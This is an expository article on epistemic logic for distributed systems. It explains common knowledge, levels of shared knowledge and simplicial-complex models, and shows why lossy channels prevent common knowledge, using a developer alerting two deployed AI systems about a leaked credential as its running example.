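# Common knowledge between AI developers and deployed AI systems when messages can be lost

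## The question, and the logic of knowing what others know

In the logic of knowledge, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The concept comes from philosophy and game theory, where it helps explain how people follow conventions and act together. Computer scientists took it up in the 1980s to study networks of machines. It matters to AI developers because a developer with several deployed systems may have to tell them something that bears on safety, and may need each system to rely on the others having received the message.

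Suppose a developer, D, has deployed two systems, A and B, that share a credential, such as a secret key that opens a company's database. D learns that an outsider has the key. Let p be the fact that the shared credential is compromised. D sends A and B a notice of p over a channel that may lose messages without notifying the sender. A and B ought to change to a new key at the same moment, because the work they pass to each other breaks down if only one of them changes. If the notice reaches A, then A knows p but cannot tell whether B's copy arrived, and D cannot tell whether either copy did. A can send D a reply. If it arrives, D knows that A received the notice, but A doesn't know whether D received the reply. Can D, A and B ever eliminate doubts like these? If they can't, how much shared knowledge can they achieve, and how much do they need?

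The computer scientists Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the problem in 1975 as a story about two groups of gangsters. Jim Gray replaced the gangsters with generals in 1978 and gave the problem its usual name. Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops above a valley where the enemy waits. They win if both attack at once, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. One general sends word to attack at dawn but will not move without knowing that the word arrived, so the other sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. The second general now doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and the attack depends on it, so it needs an acknowledgement of its own. In the version told by Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, the messenger gets through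 every time that night, but the generals still cannot agree to attack because he could have been captured.

### Local states and global states

An agent is any party whose knowledge we want to model, here D, A and B. An agent's local state is all the information it has at a given moment: its input, its memory and the messages it has received. A global state is one complete way things could be, including one local state for each agent. Suppose D always finds out about a leak and then sends one notice to each system, and never sends a notice otherwise. Once the notices have had time to arrive, there are five possible global states.

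| Global state | p | D's local state | A's local state | B's local state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both arrive | true | leak found, notices sent | has the notice | has the notice |
| Only A's arrives | true | leak found, notices sent | has the notice | has nothing |
| Only B's arrives | true | leak found, notices sent | has nothing | has the notice |
| Neither arrives | true | leak found, notices sent | has nothing | has nothing |
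| No leak | false | no leak found | has nothing | has nothing |

Two global states are indistinguishable to an agent when its local state is the same in both. D cannot distinguish the first four rows from one another, because D receives nothing back from the channel. A cannot distinguish "Both arrive" from "Only A's arrives", and when A has received nothing, it cannot distinguish the other three rows from one another.

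An agent knows a fact when the fact is true in every global state that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. Logicians write K_A p for "A knows p". In the row "Both arrive", A cannot tell which of two rows is the actual one, but p is true in both, so K_A p holds. A does not know that B has the notice, because in one of those rows B has not received it. In the row "Only A's arrives", B does not know p, because B cannot rule out that there is no leak.

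The person drawing up the table ascribes knowledge in this sense to an agent from outside, by checking what the agent's local state rules out. As Halpern and Moses stress, the agent need not be aware of what it knows or compute anything to know it. The definition therefore applies whether or not a machine is conscious or has beliefs as people do, but it does assume a well-defined local state, and whether language models have one is open to dispute. The definition can even look too generous, because an agent whose local state never changed would still know everything that is true in every row, for instance that D sends no notice without a leak.

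Two choices by the modeller do much to determine what the agents know. The first is what to include in an agent's local state. If it includes the agent's complete history, the agent never forgets what it has learned. Halpern and Moses favour this choice for impossibility proofs, because an agent that lacks some knowledge given its whole history would also lack it given anything less. If the local state includes only what the agent holds at present, a system that receives the notice and later clears its memory returns to the state it was in before the notice came. The second choice is which global states to admit. If the modeller leaves out the three rows in which a notice goes missing, every agent can tell the two remaining rows apart. This removes all doubt from the model, even though nothing has changed about what happens on the day when both notices arrive.

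### Levels of shared knowledge

E p means "everyone knows p". It holds when D, A and B all know p, which happens only in the "Both arrive" row of the table. E^2 p means that everyone knows that everyone knows p. Applying "everyone knows" k times gives E^k p, or level-k shared knowledge.

E^2 p fails in every row of the table. Reaching it takes six deliveries if everything passes through D and every message arrives. After the two notices arrive, E p holds. A and B reply, and D now knows that both of them know p. Neither A nor B knows that the other knows p, so D has to tell each of them that the other has replied. Once those two reports arrive, E^2 p holds. E^3 p does not hold, because D cannot tell whether the reports arrived.

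Common knowledge of p, written C p, means that everyone knows p (E p), everyone knows that everyone knows p (E^2 p), and so on without end. If the credential were common knowledge, no doubt would remain at any depth. For example, A would have no reason to wonder whether B wonders whether D has heard from A.

A single level of knowledge, such as the step from level 5 to level 6, can determine what agents are able to work out. Halpern and Moses introduce the subject with a puzzle that shows this. In a group of children, some have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that they themselves are muddy. If k children are muddy, everyone answers no the first k − 1 times, and the muddy children answer yes the kth time.

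Suppose there are two muddy children, Alice and Bob. Alice sees mud on Bob. If she were clean, Bob would see no mud anywhere, and after the announcement he would say yes at once. He says no, so Alice must be muddy, and Bob reasons about her in the same way. They needed the announcement even though both already knew there was a muddy forehead, because they lacked level 2. Alice thought she might be clean, in which case Bob would have seen no mud and would not have known. With k muddy children, the children start with level k − 1 and need level k, and without the announcement they would keep answering no forever. It would not have helped if their father had told each child the same thing in private, and D's two notices are private in this way.

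A group can also be better informed than any of its members. A group G has distributed knowledge of a fact, written D_G, when its members would know the fact if they pooled their local states. (The D in D_G has nothing to do with the developer.) In the row "Only A's arrives", A and B have distributed knowledge that exactly one notice got through, because no other row fits both of their local states, though neither knows it alone. Or suppose D hasn't yet found the leak, but A has logged a login from a strange address and B has a record that the address belongs to a thief. A and B then have distributed knowledge of p even though nobody knows p.

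These notions form a hierarchy. Common knowledge implies shared knowledge at every level, each level implies the one below it, and E p implies distributed knowledge, which implies that p is true. Halpern and Moses describe communication as moving a group's knowledge up this hierarchy. They call the move from distributed knowledge to knowledge held by some or every agent "fact discovery", and the move to common knowledge "fact publication". D's notice is an attempt at fact publication. The notions coincide among processors that base all their knowledge on one shared memory, so whatever one of them knows is common knowledge. When processors have separate memories and communicate over a network, the notions are all distinct.

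### The rules that knowledge obeys

Knowledge defined this way obeys a standard logic called S5_n, where n is the number of agents (three in the example). In the table below, φ and ψ stand for any facts and i for any agent. The arrow means "implies", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

| Axiom | In symbols | Applied to system A |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | K_i φ → φ | If A knows that the credential is compromised, it is compromised. |
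| Closure | (K_i φ ∧ K_i(φ → ψ)) → K_i ψ | If A knows p, and knows that p makes the database unsafe, A knows that the database is unsafe. |
| Positive introspection | K_i φ → K_i K_i φ | If A knows p, A knows that it knows p. |
| Negative introspection | ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ | If A does not know p, A knows that it does not know p. |

The axioms come with a rule that if φ is true in every global state, then every agent knows φ in every global state. The truth axiom separates knowledge from belief, so dropping only that axiom gives a logic of belief. Closure and negative introspection are strong idealisations. Closure means that A knows every consequence of what it knows, however long the proof, and negative introspection means that A has considered every possibility.

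Distributed knowledge and common knowledge obey the same four axioms as a single agent's knowledge, but "everyone knows" (E) does not. Under those axioms, an agent that knows p also knows that it knows p. In the row "Both arrive", however, E p is true and E E p is false, so everyone knows p but not everyone knows that everyone knows it.

Common knowledge has two further principles of its own. The fixed-point axiom is

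C φ ↔ E(φ ∧ C φ),

where the double arrow means "is equivalent to". In words, φ is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows both φ and that φ is common knowledge. The infinite list of levels has disappeared into a single circular condition. The circle does no harm, but it does not pin common knowledge down by itself, because a contradiction put in the place of C φ would satisfy the equivalence too. Common knowledge is the solution that holds in the most global states. One consequence bears directly on the example. If A knows that p is common knowledge, then by the truth axiom it is, and so B and D know it as well. No agent can get there ahead of the rest.

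The second principle, the induction rule, can establish common knowledge in a finite number of steps. If φ → E(φ ∧ ψ) holds in every global state, then so does φ → C ψ. Suppose that D, A and B shared a memory that they all read at every moment. Let φ be "the notice is in the shared memory" and let ψ be p. Whenever the notice is there, everyone sees it, so everyone knows φ and p. This holds in every global state, so everyone also knows that whenever φ is true, everyone knows φ and p. Since everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and the step can be repeated indefinitely. The father's announcement gives the children common knowledge in the same way. Over the lossy channel, the argument fails at its first step. The obvious candidate for φ is "both notices arrived", but this can be true without A knowing it.

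### Chains of indistinguishable states

We can check all the levels together by considering every state reachable from the actual global state. A state is reachable if a finite chain of steps leads to it, where each step goes from one state to another that some agent cannot distinguish from it. The agent can be different at each step.

E p holds when p is true in every state one step away, by the definition of knowledge applied to each agent. (Staying put counts as a step, because no agent can distinguish a state from itself.) E^2 p holds when E p is true in every state one step away, which means p is true in every state two steps away. By the same reasoning, E^k p holds exactly when p is true in every state reachable in k steps. C p requires E^k p for every k, so it holds exactly when p is true in every state reachable in any number of steps.

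In the table's "Both arrive" row, which is the actual state, all three know p, so E p holds. But A cannot distinguish this row from "Only A's arrives", where B has received nothing and cannot rule out "No leak". These two steps lead to a state where p is false, so E^2 p fails. For all A can tell, B may be unable to rule out that the credential is safe.

The replies and reports lengthen the chain. After the six deliveries, D cannot rule out that the report to A was lost. If it had been lost, A could not rule out that nothing from D ever reached B. And if nothing had reached B, B could not rule out that there was no leak. The chain now takes three steps to reach a state where p is false, which matches the finding that E^2 p holds and E^3 p does not. More messages can make the chain longer still, but Halpern and Moses proved that when delivery is never guaranteed, messages cannot give the group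 common knowledge that it would have lacked without communication.

This reading of common knowledge goes back to the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1976 defined it using the states that each agent's information leaves open. The concept is slightly older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) credits the first full philosophical analysis to David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) and the first mathematical one to Friedell's *On the structure of shared awareness* (1969). Friedell put sentences of the form "A thinks B thinks" into algebra. Lewis's analysis was about reasons to believe, and he later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate because his analysis does not guarantee that what is common is knowledge, or even true.

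### Loss, delay, stopped agents and false messages

Four problems can keep D from reaching common knowledge of p, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Each adds a different kind of row to the table of global states.

Message loss causes the problem in the example so far by adding rows in which D sends the notice but a system never receives it.

Uncertain delay can prevent common knowledge even when no messages are lost. Suppose every message is sure to arrive, but nobody knows when. A must then consider the possibility that the notice to B is still on its way. A can be certain that B will eventually know p, but can't conclude from this at any particular moment that B already knows it.

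An agent may also stop because its process crashes or an operator shuts it down. If the agents send and receive messages in synchronized rounds, D can wait one round for B's reply and presume that B has stopped if none comes. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), an introduction to a well-known result about agreement among computers, explains why this test fails when there is no limit on how long an agent may take to answer: D cannot tell a stopped agent from a slow one. If the channel also loses messages, B may have replied but the reply may have been lost.

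False messages are even worse than loss, delay or stopping. Lamport and Fischer (1982), in *Byzantine Generals and Transaction Commit Protocols*, describe a failed process that can "lie" by sending contradictory information to two others. With loss, delay and stopping, a notice that arrives still proves that there is a leak, because D sends none otherwise. Once somebody can forge a notice, the table has rows in which A holds one and p is false. A then does not know p even after the notice arrives, so the group fails to reach level 1. Extra acknowledgements do not fix this, because a forger can supply those too. The running example has this problem if the stolen key is also the one that A and B use to check that a message comes from D.

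## How a simplicial complex represents what agents know

The table of five global states is enough to work out what D, A and B know, but tracing a chain of indistinguishable states through it means comparing rows cell by cell. A simplicial complex is a shape that holds the same information, with two global states touching when some agent cannot tell them apart. Computer scientists have used such shapes since the early 1990s to find out what networks of unreliable machines can compute. Goubault, Ledent and Rajsbaum turned them into models for the logic of knowledge in *A Simplicial Complex Model for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2018).

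### Building the complex

The simplicial complex has one point, or vertex, for each local state of each agent. In the example, D has two vertices, d0 (no leak found) and d1 (leak found, notices sent). A has a0 (nothing received) and a1 (notice received), and B has b0 and b1 likewise. Each vertex is coloured to show which agent it belongs to. Each global state is represented by a triangle that joins its three local states. The state with no leak is the triangle d0a0b0. The other four triangles combine d1 with a0 or a1 and with b0 or b1, one for each possible outcome of the two deliveries.

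Triangles that contain the same local state share that corner, so the five form one figure. Four of them make up a square whose corners are a1, b1, a0 and b0, in that order, with d1 in the middle and lines from d1 to each corner. These are the triangles where there is a leak. The fifth triangle, d0a0b0, sits outside the square on the side between a0 and b0, like the roof of a house, and is the only one where p is false. The triangle d1a1b1, where both notices arrived, is at the bottom of the house and is the only one that shares no corner with the roof.

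Formally, a simplicial complex is a set of vertices together with a collection of finite, non-empty sets of vertices, called simplices. Whenever the collection contains a set, it also contains every non-empty subset of it, so a triangle always brings its three edges and three corners along. A simplex that is not part of a larger one is a facet, and each facet stands for a global state. With two agents the facets are edges, with three they are triangles, and with four they are tetrahedra. No simplex has two vertices of the same colour, because an agent is in only one local state at a time. In a pure complex, the only kind needed here, every facet contains a vertex of every agent. (Agents that stop leave gaps, which make the complex impure.)

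Each vertex is also labeled with the basic facts that hold in that local state. In the example, d1 is labeled with p because D always finds out about a leak. A basic fact is true at a facet when one of the facet's vertices is labeled with it, so p is true in the four triangles that contain d1 and false in the roof.

### Reading off what the agents know

An agent knows φ at a facet when φ is true at every facet that shares that agent's vertex. At d1a1b1, A's vertex is a1, and the only other facet containing a1 is d1a1b0. Since p is true at both, A knows p. At d1a0b0, A's vertex is a0, which is also a corner of the roof, where p is false, so A does not know p.

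Distributed knowledge works similarly, except that the facets must share more vertices. In *Knowledge and simplicial complexes* (van Ditmarsch, Goubault and colleagues, 2020), a group G has distributed knowledge of φ at a facet when φ is true at every facet that shares the vertices of all of G's members with it. For two agents, that means sharing a whole edge. At d1a1b0, A and B's edge is a1b0, which no other triangle contains, so they have distributed knowledge of everything that is true there, including p. A already knows p, but B would learn it only by pooling knowledge with A.

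Pooling knowledge does not always help. The triangle d1a0b0, where both notices were lost, shares the edge a0b0 with the roof, so A and B cannot tell even together whether there is a leak. The triangle d1a1b1 shares the edge d1a1 with d1a1b0, so D and A cannot tell even together whether B has the notice.

Two facets are in the same connected component if you can get from one to the other by moving at each step to a facet that shares at least one vertex with the last. *A simplicial complex model of dynamic epistemic logic for fault-tolerant distributed computing* (Goubault and Rajsbaum, 2017) states the theorem that φ is common knowledge at a facet exactly when φ is true throughout that facet's connected component. The house is a single connected component that includes the roof, where p is false, so p is not common knowledge at any of its five triangles. D, A and B have common knowledge only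 of facts that hold in all five, such as that A never has a notice unless there is a leak.

For common knowledge within a smaller group, the walk may pass only through its members' vertices. Leaving D out still does not give A and B common knowledge, because the walk can go from d1a1b1 through a1 to d1a1b0, and from there through b0 to the roof.

### Distance and levels of shared knowledge

The distance of a facet is the length of the shortest such walk from it to a facet where p is false. E^k p, the k-th level of shared knowledge, holds at a facet exactly when its distance is more than k.

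Two facets share a vertex exactly when some agent cannot tell their global states apart, so the earlier rule for chains of indistinguishable states also applies to chains of facets in which each shares a vertex with the next. E^k p therefore requires any facet where p is false to be more than k steps away.

| Triangle | Distance | What holds there |
|---|---|---|
| d0a0b0 (no leak) | 0 | p is false |
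| d1a0b0 (neither arrives) | 1 | p is true, but only D knows it |
| d1a1b0 (only A's arrives) | 1 | D and A know p, B does not |
| d1a0b1 (only B's arrives) | 1 | D and B know p, A does not |
| d1a1b1 (both arrive) | 2 | E p holds, E^2 p fails |

Level 2 fails at d1a1b1 because D cannot exclude d1a0b0, which touches the roof.

The rule also limits how much the level can vary between adjacent facets, because each step of a walk changes the distance by at most one. A connected complex with one facet at level 10 and another where p is false must therefore contain facets at every level in between. An agent at the level-10 facet thinks level 9 may be the highest that holds, or thinks some other agent may think so. Similar doubts arise at each lower level, down to level 0 and then a facet where p is false.

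The same count applies to the muddy children. With two children, each child has two local states (seeing mud on the other or not), and the four global states are edges that form a square. The edge where both children are muddy is two steps from the edge where neither is, so they lack level 2 knowledge that at least one of them is muddy. The father's announcement of this fact removes the edge where neither is muddy. The remaining three edges form a path, and the fact is true on all of them.

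### The same model as a graph

Logicians usually model knowledge with a Kripke model, a graph in which each dot is a global state and each line is labeled with the agents that cannot tell its two states apart. The graph for the example has five dots, with a line between every pair except "Both arrive" and "No leak".

To turn a Kripke model for three agents into a complex, we replace each dot with a separate triangle and glue two triangles together at A's corner whenever A cannot distinguish their dots, and likewise for D and B. To go back, we replace each facet with a dot and draw a line between two dots for each corner their facets share. Goubault and colleagues proved that, in both directions, the same formulas are true at a facet and at the corresponding dot.

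The translation requires the Kripke model to be proper, meaning that for any two global states, at least one agent can tell them apart. Suppose D sometimes overlooks a leak. Then "no leak" and "leak that D has overlooked" are different global states, but the agents' local states are a0, b0 and d0 in both. A Kripke model represents the two global states as separate dots. In the complex, their triangles share all three corners and so become a single triangle, where p cannot be both true and false. One remedy is to add the database as a fourth agent whose local state records any leak, even if no other agent can read the record.

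*Synergistic Knowledge* (Cachin, Lehnherr and Studer, 2024) gives an example in which two processes each add a value to a shared queue. Each process knows that its own value is in the queue, but neither knows whose went in first, so two different global states consist of the same local states. The paper represents this with semi-simplicial sets, which are looser than simplicial complexes and allow two separate edges between the same two vertices.

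Properness means that only one facet contains any given full set of local states, so all the agents together always have distributed knowledge of everything that is true. But if D, A and B have all missed the leak, they could pool everything they know and still not find it. The house cannot represent that situation.

The equivalence also requires every basic fact to be about the local state of one agent, which therefore always knows whether the fact holds. That is why p has to be assigned to one of D's vertices. This requirement adds one axiom to the logic S5_n: if q is a basic fact about agent i, then K_i q ∨ K_i ¬q, where ∨ means "or".

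### How messages change the complex

Before D sends anything, the complex has two triangles, one with a leak and one without, which share the edge between A and B. Goubault and colleagues compute the effect of communication by multiplying a complex with a second one, whose facets are the possible events. Each event has a precondition, which is p for the four delivery outcomes and ¬p for "D sends nothing". Two initial triangles and five events give ten pairs, and the five that meet their precondition are the triangles of the house. Two of these triangles share A's corner if A was in the same local state before and cannot tell the two events apart.

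Later messages, such as the replies and reports described earlier, change the house in the same way. In this example, D sends its reports only once it has both replies.

| After | Triangles | Distance if every message arrives | Highest level there |
|---|---|---|---|
| the notices | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| the replies | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| the reports | 13 | 3 | 2 |

The replies split d1 into four vertices, because D may now have heard from neither system, from A, from B or from both. This doubles the number of triangles but does not increase the distance. A has received nothing new and is still at a1, so one step through a1 still leads to a triangle where B has nothing, and another step leads from there to the roof. The reports give A and B new vertices, which appear only in triangles where D has both replies. This adds one step to the distance and brings the group to level 2.

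In *Communication Pattern Logic*, Castañeda, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2022) describe each round of communication with a graph that shows who hears from whom but not what the messages contain. Every agent counts as hearing from itself. A communication pattern is the set of graphs that might occur. The update creates one new facet for each combination of an old facet and a graph in the pattern. An agent's new vertex records its own old vertex and those of the agents it heard from. So an agent cannot distinguish two new facets exactly when it heard from the same agents in both and those agents were in the same local states.

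The paper's example is a version of the two generals problem. One general decides to attack either at dawn or at noon and sends the decision once, by a messenger who may not arrive. At first the complex is a path of two edges, because the second general has a single vertex, compatible with either decision. There are two possible graphs (the message arrives or it doesn't), so the update produces four edges. These form a path from "heard dawn" through "decided on dawn", "heard nothing" and "decided on noon" to "heard noon". On the two outer edges, the second general knows the decision, but the first doesn't know that the second knows it.

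A communication pattern applies in every global state, so under a pattern D would also send a message when there is no leak. In practice, a developer could send a status message every hour containing either "all clear" or "compromised". The complex then has eight triangles, which form two squares joined along the side a0b0. The triangle where both systems hear of the leak is still two steps from the nearest triangle where there is no leak. The status messages let A and B learn when there is no leak, but they do not raise the level of shared knowledge of p.

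### Subdivision, and how fast levels can grow

One communication pattern, the immediate snapshot, has a particularly regular effect. It comes from machines that share a memory but run at their own pace. The agents take turns in groups. Everyone in a group writes what they know to the memory, then they all read the whole memory, and then the next group goes. Each agent therefore reads what its own group and all earlier groups wrote.

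Two agents can take turns in three ways, since either may go first or they may go together. In terms of messages, each agent sends one to the other, and at most one of the two goes missing. This replaces every edge of the complex with a path of three edges. If the agents are D and A, the edge between them becomes

A heard nothing — D heard from A — A heard from D — D heard nothing.

The middle edge represents the case where both messages arrived. Each further round replaces every edge with three, so R rounds turn the original edge into 3^R edges.

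With this picture we can work out how deep the agents' knowledge gets. Leave B aside, and suppose D knows whether there is a leak and A knows nothing. The complex is a path of two edges that meet at A's vertex, and p is true on one and false on the other. After one round there are three edges on the side where p is true:

| Outcome of the round | Distance | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Only A's message arrives | 1 | 0 |
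| Both messages arrive | 2 | 1 |
| Only D's message arrives | 3 | 2 |

The agents reach the highest level when a message is lost. At most one message can be lost, so when D hears nothing from A, D can conclude that its own message arrived and that A knows p. D could not have concluded this if A's message had arrived. If both messages could be lost, D could no longer draw this conclusion from hearing nothing. The complex would gain a fourth edge joining "A heard nothing" to "D heard nothing", and no outcome would get past level 1.

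Under this guarantee, if both agents pass on everything they know in each round, depth grows quickly. If every message arrives, the agents are on the middle edge of the 3^R edges where p is true. This puts them at level (3^R − 1)/2, which is 1 after one round and 4 after two. On the edge furthest from the leak-free side, they are at level 3^R − 1, which is 8 after two rounds. The path stays connected however many rounds there are.

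Approximate agreement is one task that needs this kind of depth. Agents start with different numbers and must end up with numbers that differ by at most 1/N. If two agents start with 0 and 1, each can work out how far along the path its vertex lies and choose that fraction. After R rounds, the numbers chosen at neighbouring vertices differ by 1/3^R, so R rounds are enough for N = 3^R. According to Goubault and colleagues, solving the task requires shared knowledge of the starting numbers at a level of roughly N/2, which the agents cannot reach until there have been enough rounds.

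With three agents, one round of the immediate snapshot cuts each triangle into 13 smaller ones, as Goubault, Kniazev and colleagues (2025) describe in *A categorical and logical framework for iterated protocols*. They also show that, when the possible losses are the same in every round and do not depend on what the messages contain, knowing what one round does to a single facet is enough to construct the complex after any number of rounds. Each round's complex comes from applying that change to every facet of the previous one and gluing the results together where the old facets met.

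### What the shape adds to the graph

Castañeda and colleagues proved that updating a Kripke model and then converting it to a simplicial complex makes the same formulas true as converting it first and then updating the complex. A developer checking whether E^3 p holds will therefore get the same answer from the Kripke model and the complex.

The complex shows how facets are connected, as well as whether they are. Two triangles may meet at a corner or along a whole edge. In a Kripke graph, this difference appears only as one agent's name on a line or two. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use the difference to define a notion between distributed and common knowledge, which they call common distributed knowledge. One version allows only steps between triangles that share an edge, so each step represents a doubt that two agents would still have after pooling what they know.

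In the house, the shortest walk of this kind from d1a1b1 to the roof takes three steps, through d1a1b0 and d1a0b0, while an ordinary walk takes two. So if D, A and B could pool their local states in pairs, each pair would know p, and each pair would know that every pair knows p, which is one level more than they have as individuals. They still would not have common distributed knowledge of p, because the walk reaches the roof.

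Higher-dimensional connections can also determine whether agents can carry out a task. An agent can act only on its local state, so a decision rule assigns one action to each vertex, and the agent takes that action at every facet containing that vertex. Suppose D, A and B each generate a replacement key. Each must adopt one of the three keys, and at most two different keys may be used. This is 2-set agreement, a case of k-set agreement, in which agents may settle on at most k of the values they started with.

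The agents cannot solve this task with immediate snapshots, however many rounds they have. The rounds subdivide the triangle they start from. At each of its three original corners is an agent that has heard from nobody, and it must adopt its own key because it has seen no other. Along each side are two agents that have heard only from each other, so they must choose between their two keys. Sperner's lemma, a result in combinatorics, implies that any such choice of keys leaves at least one small triangle with three different keys at its corners, and in that outcome the agents end up with three keys instead of two.

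The complex of permitted outcomes is like a triangle with a hole in the middle, where the outcomes with three different keys would have been. The subdivided triangle has no hole. A decision rule would have to map the subdivided triangle onto the one with the hole so that its edge goes all the way around the hole, which is impossible without tearing it. Both complexes are connected, so checking connectedness alone would not reveal the problem.

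The Kripke graphs contain the same information, but it is hard to find a hole in a list of labelled lines. It is also hard to say what the agents would need to know to solve the task. In 2018 Goubault and colleagues proved from the shape of the complex that 2-set agreement is impossible with immediate snapshots, but they left open which formula expresses the knowledge the agents lack.

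## The case that lossy communication never produces common knowledge

The complex for D's notices is connected, so p is not common knowledge in it even when both notices arrive. Replies and reports add triangles but do not disconnect the complex. Halpern and Moses proved that if any message may be lost, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have become common knowledge had no message arrived. This holds for any protocol, no matter how many messages get through.

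### The conditions and the theorem

A run is a complete history of the system from its start. Halpern and Moses say that communication is not guaranteed when the possible runs meet two conditions, NG1 and NG2.

NG1 means that messages may stop arriving at any time. For every run r and time t, there is a run that matches r up to t and in which nobody receives anything from t onwards.

NG2 limits what an agent can infer from receiving no messages. If agent i receives nothing between times t′ and t in run r, then there is another run that matches r up to t′, looks the same as r to agent i until t, and in which no other agent receives anything from t′ until t. An agent that receives nothing during an interval can therefore never conclude that another agent received something during it. In both conditions, the alternative run has the same starting states and clock readings as r.

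The theorem compares a run r with a silent run r⁻, which has the same starting states and clock readings but in which nobody receives a message before time t. For any group of at least two agents and any fact φ,

C φ holds at time t in r ↔ C φ holds at time t in r⁻.

In the example, r could be the run where both notices arrive. In the silent run, D has found the leak but neither notice arrives, so A does not know p, and p is therefore not common knowledge. The theorem implies that p is not common knowledge in r either.

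Halpern and Moses prove this result for any way of ascribing knowledge in which an agent's knowledge depends only on its history and the agent knows only what is true, so it does not depend on defining knowledge by indistinguishable states. It would still hold if we counted A as knowing p only when A had an explicit and true record of p in its memory.

### Removing the last message

The proof relies on the fact that no agent can have common knowledge alone. Suppose A has the same history in two runs, and p is common knowledge in one of them. By the fixed-point axiom, A knows in that run that p is common knowledge. A's knowledge depends only on its history, so A knows this in the other run too. Whatever A knows is true, so p is common knowledge in both runs or in neither.

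In any run where messages are received, let B be the agent who received the last one. A has received nothing since, so by NG2 there is a run in which A has the same history but B's message never arrived. A cannot tell these two runs apart, so p is common knowledge in both or in neither. The new run has at least one fewer received message. The same argument applies to its last received message, using an agent in the group that did not receive it. After finitely many steps, we reach a run in which no messages are received, and p is common knowledge there exactly when it was in the original run.

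For instance, suppose B's notice arrives just after A's. If B's notice is lost, A cannot tell, because A receives its own notice either way. If A's notice is lost too, B cannot tell this from the case where only A's arrives, because B receives nothing in either.

The proof also limits the finite levels of shared knowledge, because each removal of a message is one step of a walk through the complex. If m messages have arrived, at most m steps lead to a state where none has. One more step leads to a state with no leak, which A cannot rule out because it has received nothing. A state with no leak is therefore at most m + 1 steps away, so the group's shared knowledge of p is at most level m.

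This limit depends on NG2. Immediate snapshots violate that condition because an agent that receives no message can infer that its own message arrived. This is how D and A could reach level 2 with a single delivery.

### The acknowledgement chain

D and A can reach level m with m deliveries by acknowledging every message. Leave B aside, and let each agent send its next message only when the other's latest one arrives. The complex is then a path:

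d0 — a0 — d1 — a1 — d2 — a2 — …

As before, D has found no leak at d0, and A has received nothing at a0. At d1, D has sent the notice and heard nothing back. A has received the notice at a1, D has received A's acknowledgement at d2, A has received D's acknowledgement of that at a2, and so on. Each edge is a global state, and p is false only on the first edge.

| Messages delivered | Edge | Distance from d0a0 | Highest level of shared knowledge |
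|---|---|---|---|
| none, because there is no leak | d0a0 | 0 | p is false |
| 0 (the notice is lost) | a0d1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | d1a1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | a1d2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | d2a2 | 4 | 3 |
| m | the edge m + 1 steps along | m + 1 | m |

The path has no branches, so getting back to d0a0 means crossing every edge in between, which takes m + 1 steps after m deliveries. Since E^k p requires a distance of more than k, E^m p holds and E^(m+1) p fails. The first step back always comes from the sender of the last message to arrive, who cannot tell whether it arrived. After one delivery, for example, D is at d1 and cannot tell whether A is at a0 or a1.

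The path has a last edge if the protocol stops after a fixed number of messages, but not if the agents keep acknowledging forever. Either way, a finite walk leads from any edge back to d0a0, so C p fails on every edge. Sending a thousand copies of every message would make D and A likelier to get far along the path, but it would not add a level of knowledge as long as all thousand copies can be lost.

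### Why the complex stays in one piece

The complex provides another proof, which also works for some channels where NG2 fails. Suppose that in every round each agent sends everything it knows to all the others, and that any combination of these messages may be lost. If the complex is connected before the round, it is still connected afterwards.

Suppose two outcomes of one old facet differ only in whether a single message arrives. Only the recipient's local state differs, so the two new facets share everyone else's vertices. By changing one message at a time, we can get from any outcome of the old facet to any other. Now suppose two old facets share A's vertex. Each has an outcome in which A hears from nobody. A learns nothing in either outcome, so its local state is the same in both, and these two new facets also share A's vertex.

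D, A and B start from a connected complex, so it stays connected after any number of rounds. There is therefore always a walk from the agents' current triangle to one where p is false, so p never becomes common knowledge.

Immediate snapshots rule out some combinations of losses, but they too preserve connectedness. Goubault and colleagues rely on a stronger property, which for three agents means we can get from any triangle to any other by crossing shared edges. So D, A and B would not have common distributed knowledge of p even if they could pool their local states in pairs.

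Goubault and Rajsbaum point out that how much of the complex's shape survives depends on how reliable the communication is. If the channel lost only A's messages and never D's, one round would disconnect the complex, because A would no longer have a local state compatible with both a leak and no leak. *Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem* (2021) characterises which patterns of loss make a coordinated attack impossible for two generals whose messages are never both lost in the same round, and uses simplicial complexes for one of its two proofs. The premise that some messages may be lost is therefore too weak for the pessimistic conclusion, which also requires that the losses leave the complex connected.

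### From missing knowledge to impossible tasks

Connectedness also rules out some tasks that are not defined in terms of knowledge. Suppose D and A must choose between two replacement keys, key 0 and key 1, and each starts out preferring one of them. They must adopt the same key, and at least one of them must have preferred it at the start. They can decide at different times. Computer scientists call this task binary consensus.

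The four combinations of preferences form a square. One round of immediate snapshots divides each edge of the square into three, which makes a ring of 12 edges. The permitted results form another complex, which has two disconnected pieces. One piece contains the three combinations of preferences that allow key 0, and the other contains the three that allow key 1. At least one agent preferred key 0 everywhere in the key-0 piece, so that fact is common knowledge there. It is not common knowledge anywhere on the ring, because the ring is connected and includes edges where both agents preferred key 1. The same reasoning applies to key 1.

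A decision rule would be a map from the ring to the two pieces that takes edges to edges and each agent's vertex to a vertex of the same agent with the same preference. Goubault and colleagues rule out such a map with their knowledge gain theorem. If such a map f takes a facet X to f(X), every positive formula true at f(X) is already true at X. Positive formulas contain "not" only in front of basic facts, so they describe what agents know but never what agents do not know.

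The proof is by induction on the length of the formula. Suppose D knows φ at f(X), and let Y be any facet that shares D's vertex with X. Since f maps this shared vertex to a single vertex, f(X) and f(Y) also share D's vertex, so φ is true at f(Y). φ is then true at Y by the induction hypothesis. Since this holds for every such Y, D knows φ at X. The theorem extends to common knowledge because f maps every walk from X to a walk from f(X).

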